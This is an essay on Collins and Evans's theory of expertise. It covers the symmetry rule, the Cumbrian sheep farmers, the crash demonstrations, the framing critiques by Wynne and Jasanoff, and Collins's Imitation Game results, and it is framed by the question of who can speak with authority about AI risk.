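# Collins and Evans's theory of expertise and the question of who can speak with authority about AI risk

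## The symmetry rule and why Collins and Evans limited it

Studies of Expertise and Experience is a research programme in sociology about who should count as an expert when a public decision depends on technical knowledge. It was started by Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) argued that their own discipline, science studies (or science and technology studies, STS), must again say who has real expertise and who has only an opinion. Researchers in science studies examine how scientists come to agree on what is true. Since the 1970s they had mostly explained such agreements without taking sides, and many had grown wary of saying that anyone had real expertise.

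The dispute over AI risk also raises the question of who can speak with authority. Machine learning researchers, philosophers, economists, forecasters and the heads of AI companies all make claims about whether advanced AI could escape human control. They contradict one another, and some of them deny that others have any standing to speak. In 2002 Collins and Evans wrote about fallout on sheep pastures, AIDS drug trials, and staged crashes of a train and an aeroplane, not about AI risk. Anyone who applies their theory to AI is extending it, and first needs to understand what they gave up to have a theory of expertise at all.

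### Symmetry and the core-set

Earlier sociologists of knowledge had left natural science alone. Karl Mannheim, who shaped the field between the wars, thought that sociology should not try to explain the results of physics or mathematics, because observation and measurement accounted for those. That left sociologists to explain errors, which they attributed to the believer's class, religion or interests, while they attributed true beliefs to the evidence. David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejected this split in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. His rule of impartiality requires sociologists to explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. His rule of symmetry requires them to use the same types of cause for both.

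In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, for example, phrenologists claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, and anatomists opposed them. Steven Shapin, a historian and colleague of Bloor's, treated the two camps alike, whereas a historian of the old kind would say that social ambition misled the phrenologists while the anatomists had simply looked at brains. In Collins and Evans's summary, Shapin found that what scientists saw in the brain correlated with their position in the city's politics. A symmetrical historian may still cite evidence, for instance by saying that the anatomists believed what they did because of what they found in dissections, provided she grants that the phrenologists had observations of their own.

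Bloor denied that this gave phrenology and anatomy equal standing. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he complained that critics had mistaken equal curiosity about true and false beliefs for a claim that all beliefs are equally valid. He added that a rule for treating true and false beliefs alike presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false.

Collins reached a similar rule through fieldwork he began in 1972 among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he said that he moved from the iconoclasm of the 1960s to methodological relativism in 1980. A methodological relativist leaves the truth about gravitational waves out of his explanation, without denying that there is one, because including it would make the explanation circular. If physicists come to agree that a signal was spurious, a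 sociologist who explains their agreement by the fact that it was spurious has assumed what they had to agree on. Bloor thought that Collins took this too far. He told Briatte that Collins gave the material world about as much of a role in science as a fire has in the pictures people see in its flames (the image is Collins's own), while Bloor wanted to keep the world among the causes of belief.

In his fieldwork, Collins also found a problem that he called the experimenter's regress. When one laboratory reports a signal and another looks for it and finds nothing, the failure counts against the report only if the second team did the experiment competently. Experimental skill is largely tacit, so nobody can judge a team's competence from a written procedure. The obvious test is whether the team got the right result, but the two laboratories disagree about what the right result is. People can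 tell which replications succeeded only in hindsight.

The people who argue out such a question form what Collins called a core-set, the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on it. A core-set is often small, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen research groups. Its members differ from other physicists in having done the relevant work, not in holding higher qualifications. They also fight over membership, since excluding an opponent from the set is one way to beat him. They tend to be less certain than everybody around them, a pattern Collins described with the phrase "distance lends enchantment." Core members hear every counter-argument, whereas scientists in other specialisms get a digest from journals, colleagues and the press, and a funder who must say yes or no has no use for small doubts.

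### Three waves and two problems

Collins and Evans divided the history of science studies into three waves, and apologized for the caricature. In the First Wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists took the success of science for granted and tried to explain and reinforce it. Scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often well outside it, and advice ran from the top down. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* weakened that confidence. From the early 1970s, the sociologists of the Second Wave, including Bloor and Collins, argued that experiments and theories never settle a scientific dispute without help from social factors.

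Second Wave research addressed what Collins and Evans call the Problem of Legitimacy, which is that the public may refuse to accept technical decisions made by a closed circle of certified scientists. Second Wave authors gave good grounds for including others, because people without degrees sometimes know things that official scientists do not. Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, became the standard example. But nobody had said how far participation in technical decisions should extend beyond certified experts, which Collins and Evans call the Problem of Extension.

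Collins and Evans conceded that in 2002 the practical problem was still mostly that officials made decisions behind closed doors. The problem they were addressing was academic, though it might later become a practical one. They also listed a few cases in which the public, or a campaign that spoke for it, had been wrong. In the United States, scientific advisers concluded that a battery additive named AD-X2 had no significant effect. Its users and makers lobbied so hard that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job, until protests from scientists got him reinstated. In Britain, at the time Collins and Evans were writing, parents were turning away from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over a supposed link with autism that had almost no scientific support. Collins later told Physics Today that it "seemed crazy" to him that some of his colleagues had defended vaccine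 scares on the ground that ordinary people's folk wisdom was on a par with science.

The Third Wave is Collins and Evans's name for a science studies that accepts the widening and also draws a boundary around it.

### The argument from timing

Collins and Evans accepted that Second Wave research had made it hard to justify trusting scientists by claiming that they have special access to the truth. They looked for another reason to give scientists' advice extra weight in expertise, meaning what people have learned through long experience of a subject, because an observer can recognise expertise well before anyone knows who is right.

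Expertise has to be recognised early because politicians decide on a political schedule, while core-sets may take decades to agree. During the BSE crisis, British ministers had to act on beef while researchers still disagreed about how strongly the cattle disease was linked to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people. Collins and Evans saw no reason to doubt that the specialists would settle the question eventually, but the government told the public before then that beef was safe, in effect declaring the debate over.

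A minister who must act before the dispute is over must also decide whom to listen to while it continues. A strict Second Wave sociologist cannot help him, because the sociologist identifies experts only in hindsight, though this may be a perfectly sound way to write history. Referees of the paper's first draft stated the orthodox view: one can tell who the experts in a debate were only "after the dust has settled", once it is clear whose claims won people over. Collins and Evans named this the expert's regress, by analogy with the experimenter's regress, in which successful replications are also identified in hindsight.

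Collins and Evans concluded that expertise has to be an analyst's category as well as an actor's category. An actor's category is one that the people under study use themselves. A sociologist who treats "expert" this way records who calls whom an expert, and how courts, ministries and newspapers reassign the label. An analyst's category is one that the sociologist applies on her own authority, whether or not the people she studies would agree. She can then say that a government scientist was wrong to dismiss somebody as a non-expert, rather than only report that he did.

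To persuade their colleagues, Collins and Evans pointed out that sociologists already apply the category of expertise to themselves. A fieldworker who studies physics starts with no knowledge of it and works hard to learn enough to talk sensibly with physicists. Some fieldworkers have found a science too difficult to analyse to their own satisfaction. When scientists accuse sociologists of not understanding the science, the sociologists defend themselves by citing what they have learned. People who behave this way do not think that expertise is only a label. The argument shows what sociologists assume, but not whether the assumption is true. Still, a colleague who wants to reject the assumption needs another explanation of what the studying was for. Collins and Evans based their classification of kinds of expertise on this experience of fieldwork.

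Treating expertise as real leads Collins and Evans to move the boundary that First Wave authors had drawn between certified scientists and the public. They draw it between specialists, certified or not, and everybody else, including most scientists. A chemist, for example, has no special authority in a dispute about ecology. People take part in the technical phase of a decision because of what they know about the subject. In the political phase they take part by right, as citizens or stakeholders, and a scientist's opinion counts the same as anyone else's.

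### How much of symmetry they gave up

Referees told Collins and Evans that limiting the symmetry rule looked incompatible with much of what they had written before. Collins told Physics Today that the change was "not a volte-face", since he had always pictured scientists as skilled craftspeople and had only moved his attention from truth to skill.

Collins and Evans kept symmetry central to what they call downstream work, in which a sociologist explains how scientists came to a consensus. They add in a note that a sociologist working downstream cannot openly prescribe anything. They dropped symmetry for upstream work, in which a sociologist tries to affect the course of events while a dispute is still live, for instance by saying whom a government should consult, and has to judge. Collins had already worked upstream in the controversy over artificial intelligence, where he used what he knew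 about knowledge to argue a side instead of describing how the controversy unfolded.

Collins and Evans dropped less of the symmetry rule than it seems. Bloor's rule was about beliefs, and they remain neutral on whether a disputed claim is true. Their asymmetry concerns people. An upstream sociologist judges who has the expertise to join the argument, but not who is right. When experts disagree, Collins and Evans count both sides as experts.

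Collins and Evans use the phrenology case to show that a sociologist can find political influence in science without recommending it. They accept Shapin's finding that politics shaped what the brain scientists saw, but deny that the scientists should therefore have consulted Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. Outside influences affect judges too, but nobody concludes that courts should invite more of them. Collins and Evans call politics "intrinsic" to science because it works through scientists' own judgement, and say it should never become "extrinsic", an influence that scientists would openly endorse.

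Collins and Evans acknowledge that they move from description to prescription by stating a preference, not by argument. They prefer a society in which people with experience of an esoteric specialism judge what counts as true within it. In a note they add that the whole paper depends on the reader agreeing to play the "language game" of Western science. Steven Yearley, a sociologist who refereed an earlier draft, tested this preference with Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had displayed as a work of art. Perhaps only people with the right training and enough gallery-going are competent to judge the bed, he argued, yet hardly anyone would forbid the rest of us an opinion. He asked why judgments about gravitational waves should then be reserved for physicists. Collins and Evans answered that artists make art for people to experience, which gives viewers a claim on its meaning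 that the audience for physics lacks. They accepted his main complaint, that Second Wave authors had got much of their insight by refusing to treat such things as self-evident.

The theory has no further argument to persuade readers who do not share this preference. This matters little for most people who want advice about a technical danger, because they do share it.

Collins and Evans also admitted that for a sociologist, working in both ways "may involve a degree of compartmentalisation", and they wrote that refusing to compartmentalise often ends in paralysis. Whether a sociologist can keep the two kinds of work separate seems to depend on what the scientists disagree about. If physicists disagree about a signal but everyone agrees who the physicists are, she can describe the dispute symmetrically one day and tell a ministry to consult the physicists the next. If the dispute is partly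 over who counts as an expert, as core-set disputes often are, both jobs address the same question. In her downstream study, she must be equally curious about the claim that someone is an expert and the claim that they are not, while in her upstream advice she declares one of those claims correct. She can still do both, much as a historian can vote in an election that she will later write about, but she cannot present the advice as a result of the symmetrical study. The advice needs separate support, which Collins and Evans base on the claim that sociologists of knowledge are themselves experts on knowledge.

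### The 2017 exchange

Fifteen years later the debate resumed in the journal *Social Studies of Science*, after Britain had voted to leave the European Union, the United States had elected Donald Trump, and Oxford Dictionaries had made "post-truth" its word of the year for 2016. That December, Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, had told his colleagues in science studies to claim post-truth politics as their own, arguing that it was their symmetry principle applied universally.

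The journal's editor, Sismondo (2017), disagreed in *Post-truth?*. He accepted that scholars in the field like to show that scientific knowledge could have turned out differently, but said they very rarely mean that it could easily have done so. Their case studies describe many instruments, institutions, ingenuity and checking, and any rival body of knowledge would need its own, which a Twitter account does not provide. Sismondo argued that destroying the existing structures of knowledge would more probably lead to authoritarian rule than to democracy. He also found the field's long debate over what expertise is "oddly irrelevant" when voters were rejecting expertise wholesale.

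Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics*, replied that he was rewriting the field's history. In their view, the logic of symmetry invites the scepticism about experts that populist politicians exploit, whatever its proponents intended and whether or not any politician read them. Before the Second Wave, they argued, people thought that scientific work alone established a scientific truth. Afterwards, scientific work was hard to distinguish from political work, which created an opening for every kind of politics, including the radical right. They also rejected the contrast between laborious science and easy lying, arguing that post-truth is hard work and citing Joseph Goebbels's propaganda as an example.

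Since 2002, Collins and colleagues had taken a harder line on keeping scholars' conduct and their published analyses in separate compartments. Scholars in science studies award degrees, referee papers and give prizes, all of which presuppose that some people know more than others. Their published analyses take sides too. When British government advisers declared the herbicide 2,4,5-T safe if workers took precautions, farm workers objected that nobody could take those precautions in a real field. Alan Irwin, who studied the case, held that the workers knew something the advisers did not. Collins and colleagues argued that readers feel indignant on the workers' behalf because they think the workers had real expertise. If the only trouble were that an elite had ignored some underdogs, ordinary political opposition would be enough. The example illustrates well that the field already uses expertise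 as an analyst's category. Collins and colleagues did not say how symmetrical explanation fares once sociologists treat expertise as real everywhere.

Michael Lynch, a sociologist at Cornell University and a former editor of the journal, objected to the premise they had all been arguing over. In *STS, symmetry and post-truth* (Lynch, 2017), he returned to Bloor's text and found no claim that both sides of a dispute are equally well supported. A symmetrical analyst suspends her convictions about which side had the better evidence, and she may keep those convictions as long as she doesn't use them in her explanation. She can say that a dispute could have ended differently without claiming that it should have. Lynch questioned the "apparently easy move" from a rule for explaining beliefs to a weapon against scientists. If many in the field had made that move, he argued, they had misunderstood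 the rule, but he thought it at least as likely that they had abandoned symmetry and taken up causes. He called it "the height of hubris" to suppose that science studies had supplied climate sceptics with their methods.

Lynch is right about the wording of the rule, and Bloor had said the same to Briatte ten years earlier. So Collins and Evans had less to retreat from than the word "retreat" suggests. In 2002 a referee had raised a version of the objection, insisting that one can think the boundaries of expertise are negotiable without thinking that just anyone should have a say. Collins and Evans answered that if nothing defines an expert, no one can be excluded. That conclusion follows from the view that "expert" is never more than a label, which had grown up around symmetry and which they gave up. It does not follow from symmetry alone, because an analyst can set a criterion aside while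 explaining a dispute without denying that one exists. It is harder to say how common the label view was, since Collins and colleagues did not count who held it and Lynch offered no count to show that it was rare. Lynch's reading also does not help a minister who has to appoint a committee, because a rule that never put experts on the same level as other people still gives no way to identify them.

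Fuller has continued to defend the levelling. Fuller (2022), in *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective*, answered another critic, William Lynch, with a case from artificial intelligence. Google had just put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he declared that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and experts accused him of projecting human qualities onto a machine. Fuller argued that a symmetrical judge would need a test of sentience that ignores whether it arises from nerves or silicon, and that anyone who passes should be able to serve as a judge in turn. For Fuller, the democratic ideal behind symmetry is that "anyone could be the judge of anyone else". The referee of 2002 had denied that the sociology of science led anywhere near such a conclusion, but Fuller draws it and says that he is happy to uphold it.

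## The Cumbrian sheep farmers and the main kinds of expertise

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and some of the fallout landed on the Cumbrian fells. The British authorities imposed restrictions, managed by scientists, that seriously harmed sheep farming there. Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and studied their dealings with the scientists, and sociologists came to treat the case as the model study of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans retold it in 2002 to explain their own theory, and they thought many who cited it had drawn the wrong lesson.

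Wynne found that the farmers knew a great deal about the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaves on the fells. This knowledge mattered for deciding how to treat the flocks to limit the contamination. The farmers also had unusual experience of radioactivity, because they had kept sheep for decades next to the Windscale nuclear plant, later called Sellafield, which was built soon after the Second World War. Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers had all the experience one would expect of a core-set and lacked only the formal qualifications. In some respects the farmers knew more than the ministry's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

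### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans's categories follow the stages of a sociologist's fieldwork. The sociologist starts with no expertise, meaning too little to carry out the study. After long immersion among the scientists, she may gain interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's specialist talk without the ability to do its work. This is enough to hold an interesting conversation with physicists, for example, and analyse what they are doing. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work and add to it, and visiting sociologists only occasionally gain it. Collins and Evans call these categories ideal types and expect disputes over their boundaries.

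Each kind of expertise is specific to a subject. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. They lacked interactional expertise in the scientists' field, so they could not express what they knew in terms the scientists would have found hard to dismiss.

The farmers had no certificates for what they knew, and Collins and Evans call people in this position experience-based experts. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as an oxymoron, since their dictionary defines a layman as someone who is not an expert. They also worried that the phrase seems to imply that anyone can have expertise, which would make the Cumbrian case an argument for consulting the public at large. The farmers were a small group with knowledge of hill sheep that the public lacked, and this knowledge was as esoteric as that of any group of qualified scientists. On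 this reading, Wynne had watched two groups of specialists deal with each other.

Collins and Evans thought that Hilary Arksey's research on repetitive strain injury also generalized from one group to the whole public. One sufferer told Arksey that patients, not doctors, were the experts because they had to live with the injury every day. Collins and Evans thought this claim had some justification. They objected only when Arksey drew a more favorable view of the general public's skills from it, because people who have lived with an injury for years are a specialist group too.

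Experience alone does not make someone an expert, since a person can spend many mornings lying in bed without gaining any skill that other people lack. Astrologers are harder to exclude, because drawing up charts takes an esoteric skill that an outsider could not fake among them. Collins and Evans therefore say that an analyst must first decide which fields are relevant to a question, and then decide who is an expert within them. They say very little about how to make the first decision, though they discuss the second at length. In remarks they fairly describe as "groping", they suggest that relevant expertise is continuous with the core-set's own. Knowledge of sheep is continuous with radiation ecology, for example, but knowledge of horoscopes is not.

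Scientists have sometimes been quick to welcome uncertified experts, despite their professional pride. Some called in stage magicians to investigate parapsychology and the claim of the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste that water keeps a memory of substances it no longer contains. They may have done so because magicians know about trickery and so belong in any core-set that suspects fraud. They may also have wanted a quick public rejection without the tedious work of proving that there was no effect. Collins and Evans suspect that the second motive was more common.

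Referred expertise is experience of contributing to one field, applied to another. Collins and Evans took the name from referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury. They needed the category for managers of large scientific projects. One scientist complained that after two years his project manager still did not know what it meant to detect gravitational waves by interferometry. Under the categories above, such a manager has only interactional expertise in the science, the same as a visiting sociologist. Collins and Evans considered this absurd, because the manager has done original work in another science and knows from it what making a contribution involves.

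It is debatable how far such experience applies to other fields. The managers in this case came from high-energy physics, and some of the scientists thought this background had misled them about the skills that interferometry requires. Collins and Evans give such experience little weight when scientists make claims about fields far from their own.

### Combining two bodies of expertise

Taking the farmers' advice would have added to the scientists' knowledge without requiring them to give up any of it. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if only one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that only a group with this expertise can take responsibility for combining it. It would therefore have been enough for the scientists to learn to talk with farmers about sheep and absorb what they heard, even if the farmers could not converse with the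 scientists on equal terms. Collins and Evans say the scientists seemed reluctant to develop or use this ability.

On a strict reading of the thesis about responsibility, nobody is responsible when neither group has learned the other's language, as may have been the case in Cumbria. Collins and Evans still place the burden on the scientists. They say the situation was not symmetrical but do not explain why. One plausible reason is that the government was acting on the scientists' advice, and finding out about the fells was arguably part of the scientists' job.

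They also propose that a group lacking interactional expertise should have a representative with enough of it to make sure that the two groups' expertise is combined honestly. The farmers might have had more success with the scientists of British Nuclear Fuels, the company that ran Sellafield, if Wynne or somebody from Greenpeace had put their case. The farmers would first have had to brief this person on what the scientists were doing wrong.

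In San Francisco, AIDS activists who wanted changes in drug trials became such representatives. Scientists admitted them to the core discussions only after they had learned the language of the relevant science. Collins and Evans would like scientists to hear such groups sooner, and they imagine intermediary bodies that could translate for them, though they admit this is a little naive. A translator needs interactional expertise in both fields and also a gift that journalists, teachers and novelists have, which is notoriously hard to explain. In a note, Collins and Evans add that they are leaving power and vested interests out of their discussion of Cumbria. This omission matters because a translator would not have helped if the scientists understood the farmers perfectly well and ignored them for institutional reasons.

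Years of tense dealings with the Sellafield authorities had also made the farmers more sceptical of what they were told about the plant than a stranger would have been. Collins and Evans call this skill local discrimination. They later grouped such skills under meta-expertise, the ability to judge experts without sharing their specialism.

### Owners' rights and farmers' knowledge

The farmers owned the sheep, which gave them a claim to be heard whatever they knew about ecology. Collins and Evans separate ownership from knowledge with a thought experiment. Suppose that just before the Chernobyl explosion, a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a private weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The sale would have transferred many of the rights in the matter to the financiers, but not the farmers' knowledge of sheep. The farmers would therefore still have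 belonged in the core-set, unlike the financiers.

The financiers' claim belongs to the political phase of the decision, and the farmers' knowledge belongs to the technical phase. Collins and Evans use "phase" as materials scientists do, to mean states that can exist side by side rather than steps in a sequence. The two phases differ in four ways.

| | Technical phase | Political phase |
|---|---|---|
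| Why people take part | Merit, meaning relevant expertise | A stake in the outcome |
| How they contribute | By acting in person | By something like a survey or a vote |
| Whether they can delegate | No | Yes, to a proxy such as a solicitor |
| How politics enters | Hidden inside the specialists' own judgement | Openly |

Technical contributors have to act in person because research keeps producing unexpected developments, and only someone with the skill can respond to them. A solicitor can defend a farmer's property for him but cannot judge the condition of his flock. This fits awkwardly with the advice that a Greenpeace scientist should represent the farmers, but the two ideas are compatible if the representative only translates and takes each new question back to the farmers. Collins and Evans say that intermediaries should speak as translators, not as campaigners or as experts in their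 own right.

A person's knowledge and interests can conflict. When a company plans a quarry, the people who live nearby know best how it will damage the area. Those with expensive houses also have a financial interest in opposing it, because a quarry lowers property prices. Residents who live on a weekly wage know just as much about the damage but may want the quarry for the jobs. An analyst can therefore distinguish expertise from interest even in local planning, although Collins and Evans concede that any attempt to separate them in practice may fail. They find the line even harder to draw with cars, because drivers have experience as users that helps shape the design, but they are also citizens with opinions about fuel consumption and tax.

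### The crash demonstrations

In the Cumbrian and San Francisco cases, the theory favours wider participation. Collins and Evans noticed that Second Wave authors always reached this conclusion, and they worried that recommending the same thing every time looks more like a political preference than a finding. They offered two cases in which they wanted fewer people to judge.

On 17 July 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran Britain's nuclear power stations, crashed a train at high speed into one of the flasks it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. It had invited spectators, and many more people watched on television. The flask survived intact. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything."

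On 1 December that year, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration deliberately crashed a Boeing 720 by remote control at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It carried 75 dummy passengers and a full load of Anti-Misting Kerosene, a fuel its makers hoped would prevent the fires that kill people in otherwise survivable crashes. Fire almost completely destroyed the aircraft, and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure.

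Specialists drew different conclusions. Greenpeace experts pointed out that the Board had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the blow harder, and a rail could have pierced the flask. In the aircraft test, experts from ICI, the fuel's manufacturer, noted that the crash was more violent than planned and that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. The fire was much less severe than it looked, some passengers could have escaped, and unburned fuel had helped cool the flames at first.

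Greenpeace campaigned against the nuclear industry and ICI wanted to sell its kerosene, so neither set of experts was disinterested. In Collins and Evans's theory, this does not disqualify them from the argument. People with no expertise could not have raised these points, whatever their motives. Collins tested this in a small way by showing film of the train crash to university audiences and asking them to criticise it. Unprompted, they always missed the visible features that Greenpeace's experts had pointed out. Collins and Evans give no figures for these showings, but the result suggests that general education was no substitute for knowing about flasks and railway wagons.

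Several readers of Collins's earlier work on the crashes, including Arksey, thought he underestimated the public. Collins and Evans granted that television viewers seem to have found Marshall unconvincing. They replied that distrust is easy, but that it is hard to judge a test well enough to say when it should be believed. That is a good answer as far as the meaning of the tests goes. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation of the tests to certified experts, including expert representatives of environmental and safety groups. They also noted that there are pockets of experience-based expertise in the transport of nuclear fuel, for example about radioactivity on railway sidings.

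### Who sets the question

In June 2003, *Social Studies of Science* published a set of replies to Collins and Evans, including Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) and Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003). Collins and Evans had discussed both authors' case studies at length in their paper. Wynne's aim, according to the subtitle, was to subvert "the hegemony of propositionalism", the habit of treating a public dispute as if it concerned only the truth of some proposition, such as how large a risk is.

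Wynne (2008) set out the argument more fully five years later in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"*, where he denied that he had ever been mainly interested in how much expertise the public has. His subject was framing, which is how people choose what question to ask and which concerns count as relevant before any expert answers. When officials call a dispute over genetically modified crops a risk issue, they have already decided that people's concerns are about risk. If people then reject the experts' assessment, officials can explain this only as ignorance or rejection of the science. Wynne thought this was why institutions kept renouncing and then reinventing the "deficit model", the theory that people oppose a technology because they do not understand it. In his view, people may also be asking who will own the technology, which institutions they will have to depend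 on, and whether those institutions deserve their trust.

Many Cumbrian farmers believed that Sellafield was partly to blame for the contamination, while officials attributed it to Chernobyl. One farmer had a brother who worked at the plant and also helped on the farm, as did other people in the valley. If the farmer blamed Sellafield, he would threaten the local economy and his ties to his neighbours. But he also valued his ties to farmers further away who did blame the plant. He was aware of this contradiction and talked to Wynne about it. His knowledge of sheep, which earns him a place in Collins and Evans's scheme, had little to do with these conflicting ties.

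Critics had accused Wynne of romanticising ordinary people. He answered that he had never claimed that the public knows better than scientists, and he granted that scientists have the advantage on technical questions within their training. He did claim that people "know better than you think they do" and know some relevant things better than scientists do. When he wrote that every citizen is qualified to take part, he meant in deciding what the issue is. He complained that the philosopher Martin Kusch had taken him to mean that every citizen is qualified to estimate the chance of a nuclear explosion.

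Jasanoff, who studies law and science policy at Harvard, also puts framing near the centre of her work. In *Technologies of Humility*, she named it as one of four things that governments should examine when they face the unknown, along with vulnerability, distribution and learning. In *No Funeral Bells* (2020), she argued that the facts governments use already rest on choices about whose experience matters. Her studies of American courts contain a more concrete case, which Collins and Evans described in their appendix. To decide whether a chemical is hazardous, a court may have to decide whether it is appropriate to use the LD50 test, which measures the level of exposure that kills half of the test animals. Jasanoff argued that, at their best, such hearings bring out the values behind expert testimony in a way that lay people can evaluate.

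Collins and Evans assigned these regulatory decisions to the political phase and decisions about the content of science to the technical phase. The LD50 test shows how hard that division is to apply. Toxicologists can say whether a laboratory ran the test properly, but toxicology cannot settle whether animal deaths are the right thing to count when people are worried about slow illness or harm to a river. A toxicologist who reports the result as the measure of the hazard has answered that question too, possibly without noticing.

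In *Constructing Expertise* (2003), Arie Rip criticised Collins and Evans for starting with core-sets in esoteric sciences such as gravitational-wave physics and working outwards to disputes that affect the public. He thought it would be more useful to ask how esoteric sciences take shape and how people nurture protected spaces for them, though he did not reject the close study of scientific communities. He did not advocate unlimited participation either, and Collins and Evans had quoted his view that participation is not a citizen's right as such but has to be earned by making specific claims about the issues.

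Collins and Evans said they focused on the esoteric sciences because they knew them well and because sociologists traditionally treat them as the hard case. But this focus makes framing easy to miss. Physicists who look for gravitational waves set their own question, and hardly anybody outside physics has a stake in how they put it. In Cumbria, people disagreed about whether the issue was how to manage contaminated sheep, where the contamination came from, or how far anyone should trust Sellafield. Wynne made a related complaint. He distinguished science as research from science as a source of public authority, and said that scholars who overlook the difference misread disputes involving the latter.

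### How much of the objection survives

Collins and Evans replied to their critics in the same journal issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). The reply did not satisfy Wynne. In 2008 he cited both it and the original paper as work that assumes the main question is what expertise the public has. He also said that Collins and Evans seemed to want to hand framing over to more democratic institutions as a "political" matter.

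The 2002 paper supports that reading and makes the theory more accommodating than Wynne allowed. In it, Collins and Evans wrote that specialists on genetically modified crops and on BSE should not decide alone what to do now, partly because the specialists "may not have been given questions that correspond with public concerns". Collins and Evans also described the two phases as running in parallel, with the political phase taking priority at first. If framing belongs to the political phase, every citizen has a right to take part in it, which is what Wynne asked for. He in turn left specialist propositions to people with the relevant knowledge. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests on who should set the question and who should answer it.

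Wynne disagrees with Collins and Evans about whether anyone can separate settling the facts from making the choices. He rejected the separation because many public concerns are about science itself, for instance that scientists exaggerate what they can predict and control. A parliament cannot address such a concern while leaving the scientific advice unchanged. He also thought that institutions routinely present a mixture of facts and choices as pure science, so that nobody has to answer for the choices. Collins and Evans could reply that people must be able to tell facts from choices to object to the mixture. They argued similarly that a critic who thinks science is entirely political cannot accuse cigarette companies of distorting it. This reasoning supports using the distinction to criticize institutions, but it does not show that ministries will apply it honestly.

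The part of the objection that seems hardest to answer is that someone must choose a question before anyone can identify the experts. The theory identifies experts by their relevant experience, and experience is relevant only to some question. If the ministry asks how to graze sheep so that they take up less contamination, the hill farmers have contributory expertise. If it asks how much of the contamination came from Sellafield and how much from Chernobyl, the people with contributory expertise are those who can measure and trace radioactive material, and the farmers have mainly their trained distrust of the plant. If the question is whether the valley should go on depending on Sellafield for work, expert knowledge can inform the answer, but the decision belongs to everyone who has a stake in it. The farmers know the same things in all three cases, so whoever chooses the question largely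 determines who counts as an expert. Collins and Evans's few remarks about which fields are relevant do not solve this problem.

Citizens also cannot set the question once and then leave, because specialists keep making choices about what to ask as they work. The advisers who called 2,4,5-T safe had chosen to assess the herbicide under ideal use. The farm workers asked about its use in real fields, and they were experts on that question.

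Wynne went too far, though, when he called it an "absurd scholarly preoccupation" to categorise expertise and ask who knows better. Once people agree to ask whether a flask would survive a railway accident, somebody has to examine the wagon and the rails. Collins and Evans's categories help to find that person, and Wynne's account of public meanings does not. In 2019 Collins and Evans said they had set out to challenge the belief that reducing scientific experts' influence can solve the problems of science in policy. The framing objection does not depend on that belief, because specialists could keep all of their influence over the answers while other people took a larger part in choosing the questions.

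## Harry Collins among physicists and on artificial intelligence

Collins and Evans's categories help a ministry only if somebody can tell real fluency in a specialism from a convincing bluff. Collins has a test for this, which he took himself by posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. Since at least 1990 he has also argued about what computers can know, so he is a convenient first person to classify using his own theory. Physicists have tested his command of their field but, as far as can be found, machine learning researchers have not done the same.

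### The Imitation Game

Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a parlour game in which a judge put written questions to hidden men and women who pretended to be each other. Collins was running such games by the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women are better than men at catching men who pose as women. In 2004 he and Evans began using the game to look for interactional expertise.

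Each game has three players, who sit apart and communicate by computer. The judge and one respondent belong to the group whose expertise is in question, and the other respondent is an outsider pretending to belong. The judge makes up the questions (usually six to eight), compares the answers, and says who is pretending. If the outsider has learned to talk as members of the group do, the judge should do no better than chance.

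Collins and Evans looked for pairs of groups in which one group hears the other talk far more than the reverse. Colour-blind people live among people who talk about colour, but people with ordinary colour vision rarely hear colour-blind people discuss what they see. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, likewise live among people who cannot. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and two colleagues reported that judges could not tell pretenders with long exposure to a group's talk from its real members, but could pick out pretenders without that exposure. Collins and Evans later ran the game with people who had been blind from an early age.

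In slides he prepared at the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins scored these games with an identification ratio, the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all verdicts. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they always spotted the pretender.

| Game | Pretenders with long exposure | Pretenders without it |
|---|---|---|
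| Colour vision | 0.05 (colour-blind people) | 0.33 (people with ordinary colour vision) |
| Perfect pitch | 0.00 (people who have it) | 0.73 (people who lack it) |
| Blindness | 0.13 (blind people) | 0.86 (sighted people) |

Collins did not say how many judges took part in the colour and pitch games, so it is hard to say how precise those ratios are. The results for blind people surprised him. One sighted judge had asked whether a person could tell a tennis ball that touched the line from one that landed a millimetre out, and blind respondents coped with questions like that. Collins and Evans recalled in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that they had chosen blindness to find where their "strong interactional hypothesis" would fail. According to this hypothesis, someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become as fluent as they are in any test that uses language alone.

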